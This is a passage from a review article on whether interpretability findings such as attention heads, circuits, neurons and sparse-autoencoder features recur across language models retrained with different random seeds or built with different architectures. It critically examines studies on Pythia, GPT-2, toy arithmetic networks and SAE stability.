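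Academic incentives do little to encourage such checks. Bai and colleagues argue that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run a paper's code. In their study, human experts took an average of 3.35 hours to evaluate each human-written repository, even with a checklist. Running the code may not even be possible, since *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* reports that most work of its kind releases nothing that would allow re-examination.

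Biderman and colleagues also argue that companies' production needs and worries about advanced AI have pushed the field towards explaining why a finished model gave a particular output. Someone who wants that explanation for one product has little reason to study a second model.

### The public suites of retrained models

A few groups have already paid for the training. Their suites differ in what they allow researchers to test.

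| Suite | Sizes | Training runs per size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base (110M parameters) | 25 | BERT fills in missing words and doesn't continue a text |
| Stanford's GPT-2 copies | GPT-2 small and medium | 5 | The training recipe isn't the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 |
| PolyPythias | Five sizes, 14M to 410M | 9, besides the default model | Most runs change initial weights and data order together |
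| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 1 main run | No set of retrained copies |

Researchers can fairly test the effect of the random seed by comparing the five Stanford models with one another. A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-2 small also varies the training recipe, so if the five models agree with each other but differ from GPT-2 small, the recipe is a more likely explanation than the seed.

PolyPythias offers the widest range of model sizes for studying the effects of random seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was similar across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outlier runs. This is encouraging, but they mainly measured performance, linguistic representations and training phases, not the heads that carry out a particular task. Biderman and colleagues cite the MultiBERTs paper as evidence that even high-level findings can depend on the seed.

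The number of copies limits what a perfect result can establish. Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in all *n* copies of a model. If a fraction *p* of all possible training runs lack the mechanism, the chance of seeing no exceptions is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With five copies, *p* is 45%, so almost half of all training runs could lack the mechanism. With nine copies, *p* falls to 28%, and with 25 it falls to 11%. But a single clear exception would refute the claim that every run produces the mechanism.

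The retrained copies in these suites are also small, all with fewer than half a billion parameters, while Armstrong and colleagues' largest model has 72 billion. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 models much larger than these copies, along with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can use them to follow a mechanism through training or to test a finding from another model family, but they can't use them to isolate the effect of the seed.

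Trott considers the objection that generalisability is too hard to investigate because random seeds and checkpoints are unavailable for most models. He replies that a question can be difficult to study and still matter, and that researchers do have options such as Pythia and OLMo 2. He adds that a study needn't cover everything. For example, researchers can test whether a head appears at the same relative depth in different models without using intermediate checkpoints. He concedes that closing the gap fully would probably take large-scale coordination between institutions.

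Findings in small models can be checked on copies from other training runs, and the studies that used the Pythia copies are the best evidence of this. Copies of Pythia-14M are available, so there is no excuse of unavailability for describing a circuit in that model without checking them. The largest models still lack such copies. A finding in one of them can be tested in other model families, as Armstrong and colleagues did, but if it fails, nobody can tell whether the family or the individual training run was responsible.

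### What model cards report about repeated training

Single-run reporting is also the norm for fine-tuned models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) counted how often it occurs in model cards, the documents in which developers describe their released models. The sample consisted of the 100 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in October 2026 and 200 drawn at random from the next 4,900. Two models in each group had no card.

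Three cards in the random group, or 1.5%, gave results over more than one training run, and none in the top group did. Because the random group is small, the true share among the models it was drawn from could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.4%. More than half of the cards in the random group listed a fixed random seed, usually 42. Many developers therefore recorded the seed without reporting results from any other.

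These figures describe how developers report on fine-tuned models, not how researchers report on interpretability, so 1.5% is not the share of interpretability findings that researchers have checked. The figures may not show how often developers repeat training either, because a developer can train several copies and mention only one. On two cards, developers stated that the released model was the best of three seeds but reported only that run.

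Choosing the best run matters for interpretability because the model researchers download may not be typical of its training procedure. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine base models to detect false answers, each with four amounts of training data, and repeated every combination 59 times, for 2,124 runs. If none of 59 runs fails, the formula above puts the plausible failure rate at no more than 5%. In one combination, RoBERTa-large with 2,000 training examples, most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level and several were close to chance. The experiment measured only performance, so it doesn't show whether the successful runs shared a mechanism.

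## Do the same circuits form when only the random seed changes?

Two copies of a network can perform a task equally well in different ways. Researchers can check for this most thoroughly in networks small enough for them to work out the entire algorithm. Most of these studies use arithmetic and algebra tasks, where every possible question has a known answer.

### Combining rearrangements

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on group composition. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, *a* and *b*, and must output the rearrangement, *ab*, that has the same effect as doing both.

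They concluded that the networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to every operation *a* in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. They call this assignment a representation, which is a different use of the word from a model's internal representations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*).
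3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply the result by ρ(*c*⁻¹), the matrix that undoes *c*, and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when *c* = *ab*, because the two matrices then cancel out.

The group of 120 rearrangements has six basic representations besides the trivial one, which treats all rearrangements alike. The simplest is the sign representation. It assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, so it can rule out only half of the candidates. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and can identify the answer by itself. A network can use several representations at once and add up their scores.

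The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used the standard and sign representations. When they removed the standard representation's version of ρ(*ab*) from the hidden layer, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing at random among 120 answers. Removing the sign representation's version raised the loss to only 0.0009.

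They then trained the same architecture with 50 different seeds. Most runs used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used more, and some used representations with larger matrices. None of the 50 used the six-dimensional one. The choice was therefore partly predictable over many runs but not in any single run. They had expected networks to prefer representations with smaller matrices, but this was only a loose tendency.

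Chughtai and colleagues also trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each and concluded that all 56 networks followed the same three steps. They took this as evidence for the weak form of universality, in which networks learn solutions from a common family, and against the strong form.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used an identical set-up and disputes the second step. It reports no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the 1 and −1 of the sign representation. It explains the networks with cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. Enough neurons responding to blocks like these can together single out the answer. The paper also proves that, under conditions it observed in its networks, the number of shared cosets correlates with the totals in step 3, so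 the pattern of outputs can't show which account is right.

As this dispute shows, testing across seeds may not reveal that researchers have misread the algorithm, because they may make the same mistake on all 50 networks they analyze. The finding that seeds differ probably holds on either account, because if the coset account is right, networks that seem to use different representations would be using different blocks.

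### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is simpler. It is addition in which numbers wrap around, so on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12 and described two algorithms. Both begin by placing each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle.

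The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in earlier work, adds the two angles. That requires multiplication, because

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

and attention can supply the products. Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest for the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all come to 6. The first two midpoints lie in the direction of 3 o'clock and the third in the direction of 9 o'clock, so all three are on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This takes absolute values instead of multiplication, and the units of an MLP can compute those easily. The score for *c* is

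|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre, so a single circle can't distinguish their sum from that of another opposite pair. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

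The extra factor also distinguishes the algorithms, because the correct answer's score should depend on the difference between *a* and *b* only in Pizza. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, but hardly at all in one with ordinary attention. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the uniform-attention network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

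The main experiments in Zhong and colleagues' study don't isolate the effect of the seed, though people sometimes cite the study as evidence that a new seed can produce a new algorithm. The experiments varied how much ordinary attention each network kept, from none to all of it, and some also varied the network's width or number of layers. Networks that kept more attention tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. Since each run had its own attention setting, the results don't show how often two runs with identical settings would learn different algorithms.

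Many of the networks didn't fit either description neatly. By the study's strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* questions whether the Clock algorithm ever forms in practice. It reanalysed one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. For every pair of numbers, it plotted the combined inputs to all the first-layer neurons that shared a given frequency. In both networks the points formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Pizza's midpoints fill a disc like this, whereas Clock would put every pair on the rim.

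The paper supports this with a theorem about neurons whose input is the sum of two waves:

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

If the shifts φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the pairs form a disc. If the shifts vary independently, the pairs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. The Clock shape can't occur under the theorem's assumptions. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so the paper treats them as one class.

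This is good evidence that the two networks start the calculation in the same way, but it doesn't explain why their outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues rated networks from 0 to 1, with low ratings when the correct answer's score depends heavily on *a* − *b*. The Pizza network was rated 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Two networks might form the same disc and then process it differently.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a description that covers both. They compare the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together leave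 one. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and that random frequencies are good enough.

If almost any handful of frequencies works, that may explain why different runs settle on different ones. In both tasks, the networks' general procedures are more alike than their particular frequencies or matrices. Researchers usually describe circuits in language models in similarly specific terms, by naming particular heads.

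### When heads form, and where

Nobody has worked out the full algorithm of a language model, so studies of retrained language models track individual attention heads. Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine retrained copies of Pythia at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). Each of the 36 models processed sentences from ten stories at 16 points in training. For every head, Trott calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it, and recorded the highest average in the model.

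Strong previous-token attention consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. The correlation between two models' trajectories averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. In larger models, the attention began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

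These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same time will be highly correlated, even if they reach different heights. The timing is also approximate, since only four of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000. Copies of the same size resemble each other more (0.99) than models of different sizes do (0.95), and that difference is more informative than either figure alone.

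The heads' location was much less consistent, as with the split between layers 3 and 4 in Pythia-14M. Across model sizes, Trott found only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. A claim about when these heads form would therefore have held in the copies, but their layer would often have differed. Trott didn't test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions.

Heads can also appear on the same schedule in models whose predictions are growing less alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of five Pythia copies at each of five sizes. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the previous-token heads form, the copies' predictions moved further apart even as every model improved. Copies of the larger models then slowly converged again, but copies of the smallest models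 ended training about as far apart as they were at random initialization.

Retrained copies of the smallest Pythia models don't behave identically. They disagreed most about rare words and about content words such as nouns and verbs. Researchers often ask how retrained copies can behave identically with different components, but that question doesn't apply to these models.

### Heads that pick a word's meaning

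*Start Making Sense(s)* examined a more specialised function in the same copies of Pythia-14M: using context to interpret ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The study measured the distance between a model's vectors for "lamb" in pairs of sentences containing phrases like these, and tested how well such distances predicted people's ratings of whether the meanings were related. It then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

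In the main Pythia-14M model, disabling two heads in layer 3 damaged performance more than disabling two other heads in the same layer, which is causal evidence for their role in that model. In the nine retrained copies, performance changed sharply at similar points in training, and the largest increases in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the deciding word was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest.

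The study reports no ablations in the copies, so it doesn't establish that their heads do the same job. Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. In the test sentences, the deciding word always came right before the ambiguous one, so a head that attends to the previous token would score highly whatever the words meant. One of the two heads in the main model behaved much like this, attending mostly to "of" when the researchers changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb".

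Trott found the same split between layers 3 and 4 in these nine copies, so the two studies may partly have measured the same heads. The studies shouldn't count as independent confirmations that timing is stable but location isn't.

The study came out in November 2025, before the default Pythia-14M download was corrected, so its main model may differ from the copies in training data as well as seed. Comparisons among the nine copies don't have this problem.

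### 1,210 networks compared head by head

Bali and colleagues ran the largest study of attention heads across seeds, without looking for heads with any particular function. Their smaller networks had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and were trained with one of two algorithms. They trained 50 copies of each of these 24 configurations, plus five copies of GPT-2 small with each algorithm, for a total of 1,210 networks in 26 configurations. The training data was 2 billion tokens of web text for the smaller networks and 9 billion for the GPT-2 small copies.

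A head's stability is its average similarity to its best match in every other copy of the network, measured on 100 prompts for one network from each configuration. In one network with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. In most configurations with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was near the middle, and deeper networks had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers.

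Part of this dip may come from differences in how varied the heads are within each layer. Bali and colleagues compared heads within the same layer of the same network and found many similar heads in early and late layers, but more distinctive ones in the middle layers. If all the heads in a layer look alike, each will have a close match in another copy almost regardless of what training did. High stability in layer 1 is therefore weak evidence that particular heads recur. The score of 0.70 also doesn't mean that 30% of the heads are missing from the other copies.

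Half of the configurations used Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, and half used AdamW, a variant with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads noticeably more stable in the 8- and 12-layer networks with MLPs and in all the networks without MLPs, but it did little for the shallower networks with MLPs. Performance on new text hardly changed, so a developer could use AdamW to make attention heads more reproducible with almost no downside, at least in networks of this size.

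Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability. In all 18 configurations with four or more layers, the layers with larger query weights (which help determine where a head attends) tended to be less stable, though the correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. They also report correlations of 1 or −1 for the two-layer networks, but these are uninformative because any two points lie on a straight line.

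The residual stream varied less across copies than the heads did. This suggests that different sets of heads can add up to similar totals, but the two scores are on different scales, so the size of the difference between them means little.

To test whether the unstable heads matter, they also removed each head in turn, measured how much worse the network predicted text, and correlated this with the head's stability within each layer. In later layers, unstable heads tended to be more important. They suggest that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to find again in a copy trained from a different seed.

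The evidence for that is thin. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and in a layer with eight heads, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Removing heads one at a time can also understate the importance of a head if others can take over its function.

### Do unstable heads mean unstable circuits?

Bali and colleagues conclude that circuits are less universal than the similar performance of retrained models would suggest. That conclusion goes further than their measurements, which compare one head with one other head, because a retrained model might divide the same work differently among its heads.

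Suppose a single head in the original network links "fox" equally to "quick" and "brown". In a retrained copy, one head links "fox" only to "quick" and another links it only to "brown". For "fox", the original head's attention is (0.5, 0.5), and the attention of the other two is (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each new head has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the original, close to the lowest layer average in the eight-layer network. But together the two heads make the same connections as the original, so a researcher who tested them as a pair might find no change.

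Comparing individual neurons in two small networks that add with different frequencies could easily suggest that the networks have little in common, even if both follow the procedure that McCracken and colleagues describe. Conversely, heads with matching attention patterns can have different effects on the output, as Xu's ablations in Pythia and OLMoE showed, so a stable pattern doesn't guarantee a stable circuit.

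A direct test would trace a complete circuit for one task in several copies of a language model trained with different random seeds, then use interventions to check whether its parts have the same function in each copy. Neither Trott nor Bali and colleagues attempted this. A short literature search found no study that did so for a circuit as large as the one reported in GPT-2 small, though one may exist.

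He, Wu and colleagues came close to answering this question in their work on indirect object identification (IOI), but they didn't trace the full circuit in every model. Their retrained models also needed fewer heads than the original GPT-2 small, but this may be because OpenAI used a different training recipe, not because the seed changed.

The other study that comes close to answering this question looks at the much smaller induction circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, along with three retrained copies. In the main network, two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and two in the second are induction heads.

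The method makes small random changes to one head's weights and measures whether the changes that hurt the network overall also make a particular next token less likely. If they do, the head probably helps predict that token. This gives each head a profile of the kinds of text it supports or suppresses.

According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study had used such profiles to identify the heads of the induction circuit in all four networks. In their own study, they combined the profiles into a map of how each network treats different kinds of token, and found that the maps and their development over training were very similar across the four. These results support the idea that a simple circuit can recur under a new seed. However, they come from a tiny model, and finding the circuit in all four networks doesn't rule out that about half of all training runs lack it.

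## Do the same neurons and features appear in other models?

Few individual neurons have a close counterpart in a retrained copy of the same model. In a 2024 study, Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 medium and counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, about 1.3%, met that threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

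A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had one in the others too. For the neurons above the threshold, the correlation in the best-matching copy was on average only 0.105 higher than in the worst-matching one, so a high correlation with a single copy doesn't explain why they passed.

Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons. GPT-2 medium has a smaller share than GPT-2 small, but Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, has about the same share as GPT-2 medium.

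### What universal neurons respond to

Most universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common kind activates when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, each responding to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to a comma just before the current token, to the token's position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to places in Canada.

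The neurons' statistics help explain this. The input to a typical non-universal neuron varies from token to token in roughly a bell curve. A universal neuron's input is usually well below zero, so the neuron is nearly inactive except during occasional large spikes. A neuron that detects one specific thing should show this second pattern. Every copy of the model is trained on text containing that thing, so every copy could learn to detect it. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things would have a match only if another copy happened to learn the same mixture.

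Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the output. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. Neurons that raise probabilities become more common after the middle of the network, but those that lower them outnumber them in the last few layers. This pattern held in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and, with little change, in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, even though few individual neurons match between copies of one architecture.

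There is also causal evidence for the role of one neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Setting its activation to higher values made the model's predictions less certain but hardly changed which tokens ranked highest. The experiment used 20 random neurons from the last two layers as a control. GPT-2 small has a similar neuron with an even stronger effect.

Counting matching neurons misses any feature spread over many neurons. SAEs are supposed to recover such features, but training them adds more randomness.

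### Retraining the SAE on one model

Discussions of SAEs often merge results from two kinds of experiment. Some train several SAEs with different seeds on the same language model, which measures agreement within that model. Others compare SAEs from independently trained language models, and only these comparisons test whether features appear in a model other than the one studied.

Two SAEs trained on the same model can share fewer than half of their latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, and found that they shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

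Chance can't account for the latents that did match. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine similarity of 0.7 between vectors with 768 dimensions. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the closest of 32,768 candidates would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. Real latents aren't spread evenly over all directions, so the true chance level is probably somewhat higher, but 0.15 is far below 0.7.

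Not all the unmatched latents are noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of how well the explanation predicted the latent's activity. The nearest latent in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to think that Pythia-160M represents such citations separately.

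Other studies report very different levels of agreement. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) also used a threshold of 0.7 and counted two latents as a match if each was the other's nearest neighbour. Before any pruning, only 2.7% of latents matched across SAE seeds for Gemma 3 and 2.3% for Llama. The rate at which SAE features recur evidently depends on how the researchers trained the SAEs.

### How features can differ while their space agrees

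Two SAEs can have no matching features and still describe the same part of a model's activations. Suppose that some of the activations lie in a plane. One SAE has three latents that point towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock in that plane. Any point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of these directions, so the SAE can reconstruct all of them. A second SAE, trained from another seed, uses the directions of 2, 6 and 10 o'clock, which work equally well. The closest pairs of latents are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so a comparison that required at least 0.7 would count no features as shared, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

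*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found signs of this in GPT-2. It trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer, changing only the SAE's initial weights. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region in each SAE. Their main directions in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features in others. Some overlap is inevitable, because the unstable features effectively fill about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any set of vectors on average. Better evidence comes from a simple classifier, which was trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one SAE and worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds.

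The study also tested the explanation on artificial data with known features. It placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and put 20 more in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other SAEs. This shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to cause the instability, though it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

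Unstable features also seem to matter less. They are active less than half as often as stable ones, and their automatic explanations more often concern surface details such as word fragments. To allow for their low activity, the study removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still damaged GPT-2's predictions less. That is reassuring for someone describing the model's typical behaviour, but less so for someone looking for a rare feature, because an average over ordinary text would hide an effect that appears on only a few prompts.

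### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a different type of SAE. Most of the SAEs above use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each token. An older design penalises total activity instead. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, only 0.3% of features were unstable with the older design, but those SAEs explained 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for the study's standard TopK setting. A third design, JumpReLU, reduced the unstable share to 3–5% and could match TopK's accuracy.

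More training data helps SAEs learn matching features, up to a point, but an SAE can score well on the usual performance measures long before its features stabilize. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents met Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

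These percentages may be higher than a new seed would give. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used different seeds, the share of unstable features fell as training increased from 10 million tokens but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion.

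Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model. The proportion of live latents shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead, meaning they never activated. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 out of 16,384 to about 600 out of 1,700. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

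They also report that the penalty roughly doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to push its text towards a concept. But these rates cover only latents with a valid automatic explanation, which excludes 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none from the other. Counting the excluded latents as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

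Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train several SAEs, pool their features, and build a new SAE from the ones that recur most often. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* did this for GPT-2, and after brief further training the new SAE explained almost as much variation as an ordinary one. This is probably the best way so far to get a list of features that will reappear when an SAE is trained with a new seed, but it doesn't explain what the discarded features represented.

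None of these remedies solves the underlying problem, because agreement between SAEs is not proof that they have found the features a model uses. Giving every SAE the same starting weights is an easy way to produce agreement artificially. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind researchers that all the SAEs in the company's public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. They think this probably helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

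### Features in independently trained models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured the results of both kinds of experiment on the same scale. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and looked for each latent's best match in three places, judging matches by how strongly their activations correlated over a million tokens. One of the three was Mamba, a language model of similar size that has no attention heads and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token.

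| Where they searched for matches | What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia-160M | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a retrained copy of Pythia-160M | SAE and the model's seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | SAE, model and architecture | 0.74 |

The correlation between Pythia and Mamba is 0.26 short of a perfect match of 1. Retraining the SAE on the same model already leaves the correlation 0.19 short (first row), so most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba is present even without a change in architecture.

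Wang and colleagues' average of 0.81 can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs on the same model share only 42% of their latents, because the two studies measured different things. Paulo and Belrose compared the latents' vectors and required a close one-to-one match. Wang and colleagues compared the latents' activity and matched each latent with its best partner from any layer. They also used the older type of SAE, which is more stable.

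Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular vectors and always be active together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. They also calculate how similarity falls when one SAE splits a feature that another keeps whole. If four latents each take over a quarter of the original latent's activity (measured by its square), each has an activation similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5, with the original. A threshold of 0.7 would report the feature as missing, although the second SAE represents all of it. They therefore propose dividing each latent's weight among several partners instead of matching it to only one.

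The 0.74 for Mamba warrants caution. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia-160M, so the search had twice as many latents to choose from, which tends to raise the best score. Wang and colleagues also ran the search in the opposite direction and report that their conclusion didn't change. Their baseline compares individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba, which showed almost no similarity. This confirms that neurons are the wrong unit for comparing the models, but it doesn't show how similar SAE latents would be by chance. A scrambled control like Gurnee and colleagues' would have been more informative.

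Simpler features tended to match more closely across models. Pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly latents that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Latents for more complex themes tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match above 0.95 in Mamba, but these were probably mostly the simplest features, and any model that can tell tokens apart has the information needed for those.

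### Comparing the arrangement of features

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the features of two models are arranged in the same way relative to one another. Separately trained models don't share the same axes, so "agreement" has to mean something looser here than it did for two SAEs on GPT-2.

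They first paired latents whose activity correlated best. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared the same partner. They compared the two sets of decoder vectors from the remaining pairs using SVCCA, which reduces each set to its main directions and finds the linear transformations that align the two sets most closely. A score of 1 would mean that the main directions correspond perfectly.

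The chance baseline used the same features but paired them at random. Properly paired features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B scored 0.70, while randomly paired ones averaged 0.009. A stricter measure, which tests whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other, gave 0.195 against a chance level of 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but the lower score suggests that distances between features match only loosely across the two models.

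Groups of features with related meanings also lined up. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings of the same features. This baseline is higher here because small sets are easier to line up by accident. Country features scored 0.39 between two generations of Gemma, compared with a baseline of 0.17, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

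The main weakness is that the filtering removes most of the pairs. Usually only about 20% remained, and for one pair of Llama models only 7% did. The results are good evidence that two models arrange features similarly when they clearly share them, but not that most features have a counterpart. Poor SAEs may be part of the reason so few pairs remained. When Lan and colleagues used SAEs they had trained themselves on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of pairs remained, compared with 20% to 30% for public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

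Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version gives a useful upper reference point for similarity. Between the first Gemma 2B model and its version trained to follow instructions, about half of the feature pairs matched, and the score for how similarly the matched features are arranged was 0.84. Independently trained models have a much smaller share of matching features, but the gap in how those features are arranged is smaller.

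### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single dictionary on several models at once instead of matching separate SAEs afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. These families split text into tokens differently, so the method first finds stretches of text that end at the same place for all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in every model.

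The joint dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, only slightly less than the 83.1% explained by SAEs dedicated to each model. The activity of its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as in the baseline, which matched separate SAEs after training.

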